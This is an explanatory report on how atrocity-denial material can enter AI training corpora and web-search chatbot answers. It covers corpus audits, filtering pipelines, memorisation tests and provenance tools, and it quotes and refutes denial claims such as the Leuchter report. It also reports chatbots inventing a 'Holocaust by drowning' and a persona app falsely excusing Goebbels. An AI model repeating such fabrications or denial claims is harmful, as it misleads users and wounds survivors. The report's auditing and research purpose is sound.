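# Atrocity-denial sources in AI training data and in chatbot answers that use web search

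## What denial sources are and how they can reach a chatbot's answer

Atrocity denial means rejecting or grossly minimising a documented mass crime, whether its scale, its methods or the intent behind it. The best-known case is denial of the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Holocaust deniers have published since the late 1940s, first in books, then in journals, and now on websites, forums and social media.

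Chatbots such as ChatGPT draw on the same web. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Most can also search the web before answering. So denial material can reach an answer if the model learned from it months or years earlier, or if a search retrieves it when someone asks a question.

### Denial, distortion and "revisionism"

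The usual starting point is the *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*, which member countries of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted in Toronto in October 2013. It defines denial as any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not take place. Denial may include casting doubt on the main means of killing (gas chambers, mass shooting, starvation, torture) or on whether the genocide was intentional. It also includes accusing Jews of inventing or exaggerating the genocide for gain. The definition has no legal force, though the UN General Assembly used it in a resolution of January 2022.

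IHRA lists five forms of distortion:

- excusing the Holocaust or minimising its impact, including the part that Germany's collaborators played
- grossly understating the number of victims
- blaming Jews for their own genocide
- presenting the Holocaust as a good thing
- shifting responsibility for the camps onto other nations or ethnic groups

The line between denial and distortion is blurry. IHRA classes gross understatement of the death toll as distortion, yet its description of denial includes denying the "extent" of the extermination. A more workable rule, which also fits other atrocities, is to count gross minimisation as denial and reserve "distortion" for accounts that admit the crime but misstate its scale, causes or perpetrators. Under this rule, an account that accepts the genocide but leaves out the local collaborators is distortion, while the claim that Jews in the camps merely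 died of typhus is denial. Typhus did kill prisoners, in conditions the SS created, but shooting and gas killed most of the six million.

Deniers call themselves revisionists, a name they took from historians of the 1920s who used archives to dispute the standard account of how the First World War began. Deborah Lipstadt and Rafael Medoff argued in *Holocaust deniers shouldn't be called revisionists*, a letter they wrote after a 2006 denial conference in Tehran, that deniers like the word because it lends them the standing of those scholars. In *"Revisionism" in Germany and Austria*, the Austrian historian Brigitte Bailer-Galanda (1997) also traces a personal link between the two groups through Harry Elmer Barnes, a fierce critic of American policy in the First World War who became the "father" of American Holocaust denial after 1945. Some of his books were required reading at prominent US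 universities at the time.

According to Bailer-Galanda's chronology, even the most extreme neo-Nazi groups did not wholly deny the gas chambers until the 1970s. A run of books published between 1973 and 1979 set the standard arguments, and she found almost no new themes in the two decades after. Deniers have been rewording much the same claims ever since, so a model's training data could contain a great many versions of one claim.

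### Who publishes it

*Holocaust Denial*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that monitors extremists, describes the main English-language publishers of denial material. The Institute for Historical Review, which Willis Carto formed in 1978, ran a journal that looked academic. The journal has ended, but the institute's website still publishes and sells denial texts. The Committee for Open Debate on the Holocaust, founded in 1987, has a series of "handbooks", an online quarterly, a bookshop and, more recently, a free online encyclopedia. The encyclopedia is probably the format best suited to a chatbot, since each entry answers a question somebody might type.

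These publishers' central claim is that the gas chambers did not exist or served only to delouse prisoners. The evidence against it includes German construction records, testimony from perpetrators and survivors, and the physical remains. The High Court in London examined that evidence in detail when David Irving, the best-known denier in Britain, sued Lipstadt for libel, and it ruled against him in 2000.

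Forums and social media supply shorter and cruder material. In 2020 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found 2,300 items on Reddit, 9,500 on YouTube and 19,000 on Twitter that mentioned "Holohoax", deniers' slang (cited in Bricman, Jikeli and colleagues, 2024, in *The Fragility of Freedom*). Some of those items may be attacks on denial, because the figures count all mentions. Bricman also writes that outright denial has become less common since several high-profile court cases discredited it, while distortion has spread and is often harder to identify.

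Governments also deny atrocities, and the standard example is the Armenian genocide. From 1915, the Ottoman authorities deported and massacred their Armenian subjects. Successive Turkish governments have accepted that many Armenians died but deny that the state set out to destroy them. German and American diplomats reported the killing as it happened, and in 1919 Ottoman courts-martial convicted wartime leaders over the massacres. The UN Office on Genocide Prevention's *Combating Holocaust and Genocide Denial* (2022) warns that survivors feel especially vulnerable when denial comes from officials and state media. Official denial is also hard to filter because a ministry's website does not resemble a neo-Nazi forum.

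Five other atrocities come up repeatedly in work on chatbots and denial.

| Atrocity | What deniers dispute | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor, Ukraine, 1932–33 | That there was a famine, or that Soviet policy caused it | Soviet grain seizures starved millions. Historians still argue over whether it was genocide. |
| Nanjing, 1937–38 | That Japanese troops carried out a large massacre | The Tokyo war crimes tribunal put the dead above 200,000. Historians' estimates run from tens of thousands to 300,000. |
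| Cambodia, 1975–79 | The death toll and the Khmer Rouge's responsibility | Some 1.5 to 2 million people died. A UN-backed court convicted senior leaders. |
| Rwanda, 1994 | That extremists planned the killing of the Tutsi | Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people in about 100 days. An international tribunal convicted organisers of genocide. |
| Srebrenica, 1995 | The number executed, or that the dead were civilians and prisoners | Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys. International courts ruled it genocide. |

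The cases are not equally settled in law. The UN office notes that regional courts have upheld bans on denying the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide, but not bans on denying genocides that no international tribunal has recognised. A chatbot is therefore describing a real dispute if it says the Holodomor's status as a genocide is disputed, but it is repeating denial if it says there was no famine.

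### The training route

A denial encyclopedia might have a page about a single camp, written in tidy English. Before that page can reach a chatbot's answer, a crawler has to collect it. A crawler is a program that follows links and copies what it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive whose October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. A site can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but a site that exists to spread denial has little reason to do so.

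What happens next is usually a trade secret. An exception is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The developers took 104 Common Crawl archives, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. They then cut these down in stages:

1. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Further rules dropped documents that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.
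2. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages. That left 9.7 billion documents.
3. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics and another scored their quality.
4. The developers chose how much of each topic and quality band to use. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, and web pages supplied 76.1% of its 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

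The imagined page would easily get through the first stage unless its domain was on the blocklist. Deduplication would remove all but one of its mirror copies, but would not remove the same argument reworded. The quality classifier was trained to favour text resembling plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations over ordinary web pages, so it does not directly measure whether a page is true. Denial journals imitate scholarship, including its footnotes, and may score fairly well.

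About a third of the documents in the cleaned pool reached the final mix. A history page probably had a lower chance, since the mix leans heavily towards science and software, but a high quality score would have raised it. These numbers don't measure denial and show only that nothing in the general procedure is aimed at it.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a different filtering pipeline, which blocks known malicious domains and then runs a separate classifier to detect "policy-prohibited data". Whether this catches a denial page depends on what the policy prohibits and whether the classifier recognises denial written in polite language.

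Finally, the model predicts each next token in the text, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct token more likely next time. A single page changes the weights very slightly. A later round of training teaches the model to behave as an assistant, which can include rejecting claims that were in the corpus. Finding denial in the training data therefore does not show that the chatbot will repeat it.

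### The search route

Somebody might ask ChatGPT about the same camp while the page is online. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how a search works. ChatGPT may search without being asked to. It typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers, and it may send narrower queries after looking at the first results. It ranks the results using several factors meant to favour relevant and reliable pages, then writes an answer that may include clickable citations.

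ChatGPT can rewrite a user's question before searching the web. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about the latest drugs targeting a protein called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". A sceptical question about a camp might become a neutral query about its death toll, or a query that keeps the scepticism and so matches pages by deniers. ChatGPT can also use a person's approximate location and saved memories when it writes the query, so two people who type the same words may get different sources, which makes the system harder to audit.

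The denial page may appear near the top of the search results if museums and historians have written little about the camp, because it has few other pages to compete with. Researchers call this situation a data void. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and tells users to check that the source supports the answer.

### Why one route is easier to inspect

A search-grounded answer is one that the model writes from pages it has just retrieved. A reader can open a cited page, see who published it and complain, and the operator can drop the domain from its results the same day.

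An answer that the model produces from memory, without searching, offers no such way to trace its sources. In *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023) point out that older search systems, though opaque, returned excerpts that people could trace to an origin, whereas a generative model composes new text. If the developer publishes the training corpus, as with *Olmo 3*, outsiders can at least search it for a phrase. A match proves only that the model could have learned the phrase there.

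A model can also retain what it learned from a denial site after the site closes. If a site had shut down in January 2025, its pages could still have been in the crawls behind *Olmo 3*, and they would stay in that corpus for as long as anyone used it. The developer can train the assistant to refuse or rebut a claim, or filter its output, but these measures change what the chatbot says without reliably removing what the model learned. The reliable way to remove a source is to train the model again without it.

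However, products now combine the two methods, as Makhortykh and colleagues noted of Bing's early chatbot. A model that has searched the web can still draw on what it learned in training, so a false sentence can appear beside a good citation. An answer may also cite a denial site to rebut it, so such a citation is not always a failure.

### UNESCO's 2024 warning

The best-known statement of the problem is *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper that UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress commissioned from Mykola Makhortykh, a researcher at the University of Bern. The ABC News article *AI could help spread false information on Holocaust, UNESCO report warns* presented it as a warning of a possible new surge in denial. The paper contains both findings and forecasts, which deserve different weight.

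Its firmest evidence about denial itself concerns search engines. In 2020 and 2021, between 8% and 14% of the top ten results on Yandex and Bing for "Holocaust" in Cyrillic script promoted denial. The same query in Latin script returned no such results in 2021. Chatbots that search the web depend on the same kind of ranking, though no chatbot was tested.

Most of the evidence on chatbots concerns invented material. ChatGPT made up a "Holocaust by drowning", a campaign of mass drownings that never happened. Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, fabricated quotations from witnesses and described a 1941 massacre at Liubar in Ukraine using details from the better-known one at Babyn Yar. These errors are serious, but they look like the result of gaps in a model's knowledge, and nothing about them suggests they came from a denial website. Makhortykh also reports small experiments in which ChatGPT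 and Bing's chatbot, given definitions of the types of falsehood, recognised as false the claim that the gas chambers were used for disinfection. They were less reliable on claims that were only partly false.

The output closest to denial came from Historical Figures, an app that let users talk to simulated Nazis. It falsely claimed that Joseph Goebbels had tried to prevent violence against Jews. Goebbels instigated the pogrom of November 1938 and pressed for the deportation of Berlin's Jews. The source of the claim is unclear, because an app that plays Goebbels may produce excuses for him without having learned from a denial site.

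The paper mentions denial websites "incorporated into training data" only once, in a parenthesis, as an example of how errors might arise, and offers no measurements. UNESCO's announcement, which IHRA carried as *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, is more careful and says that tools "may" be trained on such sites. That was a reasonable guess in 2024.

The rest is a prediction that deniers would fabricate testimony and footage, and that people who know such fakes exist would begin to doubt authentic evidence. Both could happen even if no chatbot had been trained on a denial source or retrieved one.

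### What kind of evidence could settle it

Several kinds of study are relevant to the two routes, training data and web search, but each is fairly narrow in scope. Many measure extremist text or propaganda in general, so their results apply to denial only by analogy.

- Audits of training corpora can show whether denial sources are present and in what quantity.
- Analysis of filters can show which pages a developer's rules would keep, including the ones with footnotes.
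- Measurements of crawler blocking can show whether reputable history is becoming scarcer in the data while denial stays freely available.
- Controlled training experiments, in which researchers add or remove text and compare the resulting models, are the only direct test of whether that text changes behaviour.
- Tests of the same model with search on and off can help separate what it learned from what it fetched.
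- Incidents in deployed chatbots prove that a failure can happen to real users. They say little about how often, and the cause may be an instruction from the operator rather than any source.

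## Audits of training corpora: how much extremist and denial text they contain

Researchers have counted hateful and extremist text in training corpora since at least 2021, but none seem to have published a count of atrocity denial. The closest figures are for hate speech, extremism and state propaganda. The methods used to produce these figures are more useful for measuring denial than the figures themselves.

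### Hate speech in Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl archive from late 2020. After filtering by language they had 5.8 million pages, and they ran three hate-speech detectors over them:

- A neural network that had learned from social media posts flagged 5.24% of pages.
- A simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.02%.
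- A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches.

The similar totals are a bit misleading because the detectors picked up different things. The word list caught racial slurs. The neural network flagged many pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The statistical classifier also found debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, the closest any detector came to finding denial. The threshold also matters a great deal. When a single match was enough, the word list flagged 17.78% of pages, nearly three times as many.

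Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common way of cleaning web data, which scores each page by how closely its language resembles Wikipedia's. It worked well on pornography. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98% of the worst-scoring third and only 0.08% of the best. For hate speech, two detectors flagged modestly fewer pages in the best third than in the worst, but the neural network flagged about the same share of each (5.66% of the worst third, 5.77% of the best).

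In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) later ran a toxicity classifier over ten corpora, and it flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. These figures are a poor measure of denial, which can be written without slurs.

For the Mozilla Foundation report *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's staff and found that the organisation deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive, partly so that researchers can study it. Developers are supposed to do their own filtering. Baack also found that the crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, so an obscure denial site may have only a few of its pages in the archive, even if it allows every crawler.

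### The C4 domain list

In April 2023, The Washington Post published a searchable list of the websites in C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus". Google made C4 by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot, and C4 made up 15% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model.

Two Washington Post journalists explained how they analysed the C4 corpus in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. They started with the 1,000 largest domains, but these held only 8% of the corpus's tokens. They then asked the Allen Institute for AI, which had recreated C4, for the full list of 15.7 million domains. An analytics firm could not categorise about a third of the domains, often because the site had gone offline.

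According to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, the white-supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th on the list by tokens, and the message board 4chan ranked 484,297th. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of tokens.

The size of one blog helps show how much text these ranks represent. Willison (2023), a programmer, looked up his own blog and found that it ranked 106,649th in C4, with 189,767 tokens. Stormfront ranked nearly 80,000 places higher, so it must have had more tokens. Elazar and colleagues counted 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens in C4, or about 420 tokens per document. Stormfront's text was therefore equivalent to at least 450 average documents, and Kiwi Farms' to about 150.

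Stormfront's users often post Holocaust denial, but the site's rank reflects all the text on the forum, not only the denial. No published account of the list seems to give a rank or token count for a dedicated denial publisher such as the Institute for Historical Review, even though the Post's tool let any reader look up a domain.

The journalists also searched the text itself and found 72,000 mentions of "swastika". That count alone is nearly useless as a measure of extremist content, because the word appears in museum captions, news reports about vandalised cemeteries and guides to Hindu temples as well as in neo-Nazi writing.

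### Extremist text in Dolma

In August 2026, Nikolaev and Mattheis published a much more careful audit, *Beyond the pale*, which looked for extremist text in Dolma, the 3-trillion-token English corpus used to train the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo models. Most of Dolma comes from widely used collections such as Common Crawl and C4, so Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on the same documents.

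They drew a random sample of 200,000 documents and had four language models label each one as extremist or not. Since "extremist" has no agreed meaning, they used three definitions:

- **The UK government's:** promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create a permissive environment for others to do so.
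- **J. M. Berger's:** believing that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group.
- **Alex Schmid's:** a list of traits, such as being antidemocratic, intolerant and willing to use any means, including political violence.

They also ran a version in which a document could satisfy any of the three. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked every document the others had flagged. The combined version gave the following results.

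| Model | Documents flagged | Confirmed by the recheck | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 | 56% |

Llama's results were inconsistent, because it flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone (1,356) than when a document could meet any of the three definitions. The other models didn't have this problem, though they differed widely in how many documents they flagged. After the recheck, all four totals are fairly close, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the same fifth model made the final decision each time.

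Mattheis, who studies extremism, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. They broke down like this:

- Ten contained extremist narratives. Nine were right-wing, including two that called openly for violence, and one was left-wing.
- Six were hate speech without a recognisable extremist narrative.
- Four were news articles about extremism or terrorism.
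- Four were violent or fiercely partisan, but not extremist.
- Four were political arguments from outside Europe and North America, which Mattheis could not classify without more context.
- One tried to make extreme ideas sound normal.
- One was harmless.

Of the 30, 16 were extremist or hateful, just over half. The recheck had confirmed between 150 and 217 of Gemma's documents, depending on the definition. Half of that is roughly 100 documents in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000.

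Dolma has about 5 billion documents, not counting computer code. One in 2,000 of those would be 2.5 million. Nikolaev and Mattheis allow for a possible tenfold overcount, which would still leave 250,000, and conclude that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of such documents.

### How far to trust 1 in 2,000

This estimate rests on only 30 texts. If 16 of the 30 are extremist or hateful, the true share among all the confirmed documents could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70% (a 95% confidence interval). Assuming about 200 confirmed documents, that means 72 to 140 extremist or hateful documents in the sample and 1.8 to 3.5 million across Dolma. Counting only the ten extremist texts, without the hate speech, lowers the central estimate to about 1.7 million, with a range of roughly 1 million to 2.6 million.

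The tenfold discount more than covers all of this, but it doesn't deal with every problem. One person did all the reading, and all 30 texts came from the most cautious of the four models. Errors in the other direction are also likely, because nobody rechecked the documents that the models had classified as harmless. Nikolaev and Mattheis admit that they have no convincing way to recheck them, so they call their figure a lower bound.

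I would trust the order of magnitude for extremist and hateful text taken together, but it is not a measurement of denial.

 

None of Mattheis's categories is for denial, and a classifier using all three definitions could miss a polite denial article. The SS murdered people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, but an article could claim that the chambers were only for delousing clothes without calling for hostile action or attacking democracy. A classifier would have to recognise that the article prepares the ground for people who do those things. The closest example in the sample is the one text that tried to make extreme ideas sound normal. Nikolaev and Mattheis point out that writers often design such texts to stay within the rules.

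None of the 30 texts was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because online platforms comply with official lists of terrorist organisations, which focus on jihadism. If so, legal pressure on publishers can reduce how much extremist text reaches a corpus years later. Denial faces much less such pressure in the United States, where the First Amendment protects it.

### Why source domains helped little

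Nikolaev and Mattheis traced the extremist and hateful texts to their source domains and found that a list of bad domains would have missed most of them. Every text came from a different domain, and most of the openly extremist sites had supplied just one document to the whole sample. Other texts came from sites that few people would think to block, including an Israeli security news site and a satirical encyclopedia. Kiwi Farms was the exception, with five documents in the sample, and the researchers concede that some filtering by domain was perhaps in order.

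One of the sources was an archive of leaked chats that a media collective had published to expose extremists. Visitors to the archive's website can see why the chats are there, but a training corpus may contain the chats without that context.

Searching by domain may work better for denial than for extremism in general, because a handful of publishers produce much of the long-form denial material in English and tend to keep it on their own websites. Denial in forum posts and comment sections would be as scattered as the extremist texts in Dolma.

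### Why random samples miss denial

Suppose one page in 10 million comes from a denial source. Dolma would then contain 500 denial pages. A random sample of 200,000 documents would contain 0.02 of them on average, so about 98 in 100 such samples would contain none. The rate is hypothetical but not absurdly low, since Kiwi Farms supplied about one token in 2.5 million of C4.

If an audit finds no denial pages in a sample of 200,000 documents, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 200,000. A corpus of 5 billion documents could still contain up to about 75,000 denial pages.

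At the assumed rate, an auditor would need to sample 30 million documents for a 95% chance of finding even one denial page. Finding 100, enough for a rough estimate, would require a sample of a billion documents. That is a fifth of the corpus, so it would make more sense to search all of it.

### Tools that search a whole corpus

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made it fast to count phrases in a very large corpus. Its program sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from their positions. Each search halves the remaining list at every step, so it takes only about 42 steps even for 3 trillion tokens.

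A count on RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Building the index took about two days on one machine. The program can also retrieve the documents themselves and search for combinations of phrases. Liu and colleagues put a public search page online for four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, C4 and the Pile), so a historian with no programming skills could use it.

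*What's In My Big Data?* describes a different toolkit, which can count domains as well as search for words. Elazar and colleagues count each domain by documents and by tokens, and the two counts produce different rankings. In C4, the New York Times has the most documents, while Google Patents has the most tokens. A denial publisher that posts whole books might therefore make up a much larger share of a corpus's tokens than of its documents.

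They also found that about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. A phrase that occurs 400 times in such a corpus may come from one page and 399 copies of it, rather than from 400 separate sources. The copies still matter because they make a model train on the same text repeatedly.

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a program they built to trace a model's answer back to the text that the model trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the program splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs word for word in the training data. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, for instance, it matches "Born on March 30, 1968, in", a phrase that many biographies might contain.

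OLMoTrace's need for exact wording is a serious weakness here. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in computer code. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents shared. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. A model could easily learn a claim that deniers have reworded many times and state it in words that match no training document.

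### How to search for denial

Searching a corpus by domain is the easier half of the work, and researchers have already done it for state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) started with a database of state media outlets, had a language model suggest web addresses for each one, and checked the suggestions by hand, which left 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every page from those addresses that appeared in FineWeb, a large filtered version of Common Crawl. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole corpus.

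Li and colleagues studied state media rather than denial, but their work bears on denial by governments. Turkish state outlets account for 2.3 million pages in the English part of FineWeb and 3.4 million in the part that covers other languages. Serbian outlets account for about 75,000 and 991,000. Li and colleagues did not count how many of those pages discuss the Armenian genocide or Srebrenica, or examine what the pages claim about them. The dataset is public, so anyone can now check.

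For Holocaust denial, an auditor could start from the publishers that the SPLC names. Besides the two main organisations, these include Castle Hill (the publishing arm of the Committee for Open Debate on the Holocaust) and a smaller publisher, Clemens and Blair. The auditor would add old web addresses and mirror sites, then count the pages and tokens from each. The list could also be used as a blocklist. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data, and its developers believed they were the first to do so.

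The phrase search is harder to interpret. It might go as follows:

1. The auditor collects distinctive wording, such as deniers' slang, the titles of their books and slogans that historians and courts have documented.
2. A tool like infini-gram counts each phrase and retrieves the documents, and the auditor removes duplicates.
3. Two people, at least one of them a historian, read a random selection. They record whether each page promotes the claim, rebuts it, reports it neutrally or is about something else.
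4. The auditor multiplies the number of documents by the share that promote denial, and gives a margin of error.

As a made-up example, suppose a set of phrases matched 1,500 different documents, and reading a sample of 200 showed that 60 promoted denial. The estimate would be 30% of 1,500, or 450 documents, with a range of about 360 to 550. Counting every match would have given 1,500, more than three times as many.

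Auditors have to read the documents a search returns, because rebuttals quote denial. The denial slogan "No holes, no Holocaust" refers to a ruined gas chamber at Auschwitz-Birkenau and rests on the false claim that its roof had no openings through which the SS could have dropped poison. Aerial photographs from 1944 show marks on the roof at the openings, and investigators later located most of them in the ruins. People who explain this evidence quote the slogan, so a search for it returns both deniers and those refuting them. A search for David Irving's arguments would likewise return the judgment in his libel case, which sets them out at length before rejecting them.

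A keyword search for denial text can also match accurate pages. The camps had delousing chambers for clothing, for example, and a museum page about them would contain some of the same words as a denial tract.

There is good reason to run both searches, because a domain search misses forum posts, reposted extracts and comments, and a phrase search misses denial in new wording. An auditor could partly fix the phrase search by comparing short runs of words against a collection of known denial books, which would catch lightly edited passages but also more rebuttals.

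### From the archive to the model

These audits require an open corpus, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not publish theirs. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, tried a way around this problem in *Pravda in the pipeline*. It covers Russian and Chinese state propaganda and contains no evidence about atrocity denial, but its method would work well for studying denial.

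The researchers first checked whether Common Crawl had archived known propaganda pages. They then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been trained to act as an assistant and only continues the text it receives. They gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. A model that can reproduce an obscure article nearly word for word was almost certainly trained on a copy.

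The results were mixed:

- Common Crawl had archived an article by the Russian broadcaster RT at least 17 times in 2023. The article promoted the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
- Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from "Reliable Russian News", a site in a Russian influence campaign. The model reproduced none of the text that the researchers tried.
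- Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's robot does not run JavaScript, so it had saved empty pages. The network's press releases were ordinary text, and the model recited one of them almost perfectly.

The audit takes its name from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, but could not properly test the network's influence on models. Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, so it predates nearly all of these pages. DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, a much stronger claim than any it tested.

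DFRLab takes the failure to recite text from Reliable Russian News as a sign that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee a place in the training data. That is true in general, because Meta filters its data, but a model may also have trained on a page without memorising it, especially if the page appeared only once. A successful recitation shows that the text was in the training data, but not which site it came from, because popular articles are copied across the web.

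Denial is in some ways an easier subject for this test because many denial texts are decades old and predate every model's cutoff. Their publishers also mostly use plain web pages that a crawler can read. A researcher could give a model the openings of denial pamphlets, rebuttals and unrelated pages of similar age, then compare how often it completed each type. The unrelated pages would show how much the model memorises of other text.

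### Why a count does not measure influence

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), searched for Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, by comparing runs of five words. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

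The same could easily happen with denial. If Dolma contained 500 denial pages, they would make up one in 10 million of its documents. That is probably negligible for Auschwitz, which has vast numbers of reliable pages written about it. But if a small camp had 40 reliable pages and ten from deniers, a fifth of the pages a model could learn from would be denial. A useful audit would therefore also count the reliable pages on the same subject.

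Even that would not show how a chatbot answers questions. When Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed 3% to 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web text. This was evidence of memorisation, but to find out whether the material could change a model's answers, they had to train a model on more of it and compare its answers before and after.

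Nobody can infer that effect from a page count, partly because later training can override it. A model may also need to be trained on some denial text to recognise denial, in which case the same 500 pages could help it answer well.

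## Why footnoted denial can pass filters that remove abuse

How much denial material a model trains on depends partly on what its developers filter out beforehand. Most of their filters target pornography, spam and abusive language. Long-form Holocaust denial contains little of this because its writers want it to look like history.

### The scholarly form of denial

The Institute for Historical Review launched its *Journal of Historical Review* in 1980. According to SPLC's *Institute for Historical Review*, the group tried to avoid blatant slurs against Jews and preferred reasonable-sounding distortions of history and science. Its writers discussed the properties of Zyklon B, the cyanide pesticide that the SS used in gas chambers, and the capacity of the ovens at the death camps. The journal had stopped by 2003. The Committee for Open Debate on the Holocaust has continued the format with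 handbooks from 2014 and an online quarterly from 2015, according to SPLC.

A typical denial article has a calm tone, footnotes to archives and often a table of quantities. *Holocaust denial 1*, a set of teaching notes from Lund University, explains that such work differs from real history in the order of its steps. Historians ask a question, look at the evidence and then answer, whereas deniers start with the answer and manipulate whatever evidence they find.

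David Irving's argument about coke at his London libel trial shows how this works with numbers. Irving assumed that burning one body took 35 kg of coke, and argued that deliveries to Auschwitz fell far short of what the SS would have needed. His division was correct, but his figure for each body was too high. Robert Jan van Pelt, an architectural historian who testified for Deborah Lipstadt, showed from wartime documents that 3.5 kg was enough if the ovens ran continuously and burned many bodies together. The same deliveries would then have sufficed for ten times as many bodies.

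The best-known technical text is the Leuchter report of 1988. Ernst Zündel, a German-born publisher on trial in Canada for spreading denial, sponsored it as part of his defence. Fred Leuchter, an American who designed execution equipment, chipped samples from the walls at Auschwitz and had a laboratory test them for cyanide. He concluded from the low readings that the SS had gassed nobody there. The report is wrong for at least two reasons:

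- Leuchter assumed that it takes more cyanide to kill people than to fumigate clothes. It takes 22 times less.
- Cyanide soaks into brick and plaster to a depth of no more than a tenth of the width of a human hair. Leuchter took thick samples, which the laboratory ground up before testing. If a sample was a centimetre thick, that would have diluted the surface layer about a thousandfold.

Irving accepted in court that the report was fundamentally flawed. Polish forensic scientists later took more careful samples and found cyanide in the ruins of the gas chambers.

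The calm tone of this literature was never consistent. The historian Jonathan Petropoulos, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Journal of Historical Review*, called the journal "shockingly racist and antisemitic" and noted that it ran articles on American racial policy beside those about gas chambers. That is a fair objection to calling the literature polite, but it may not help a filter much. Anyone who leafed through an issue would have seen the racist articles and judged the rest accordingly. A filter scores each web page separately, so it could remove the racist article and keep the one about gas chamber ventilation, which would then reach the model without the evidence of the journal's racism.

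Denial may be changing. Searchlight's *Plug pulled on Holocaust denial 'summit'* (2026) reports that the movement's original leaders are dead or dying, and that the organisers of a planned conference had advertised a new generation of online conspiracy theorists alongside veterans such as Germar Rudolf, who went to prison in Germany over his own report on the Auschwitz gas chambers. If the newcomers write more crudely, filters will catch more of what they produce, but the older books and articles will still be online.

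### One footnote from the Irving trial

On the night of 9 November 1938, Nazis across Germany attacked Jews and wrecked their homes, shops and synagogues. In his biography of Joseph Goebbels, Irving wrote that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, responded by telexing instructions to police authorities to restore order and protect Jews and their property. A footnote cited document 3052-PS from the Nuremberg trials.

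Heydrich did send a telex, at 1.20 in the morning. In it he told the police *not* to obstruct the attacks as long as the rioters kept within a few limits. Rioters could destroy Jewish shops and homes but not loot them. They could burn a synagogue only if the fire would not spread to nearby buildings. They had to leave non-Jewish shops and foreign citizens alone.

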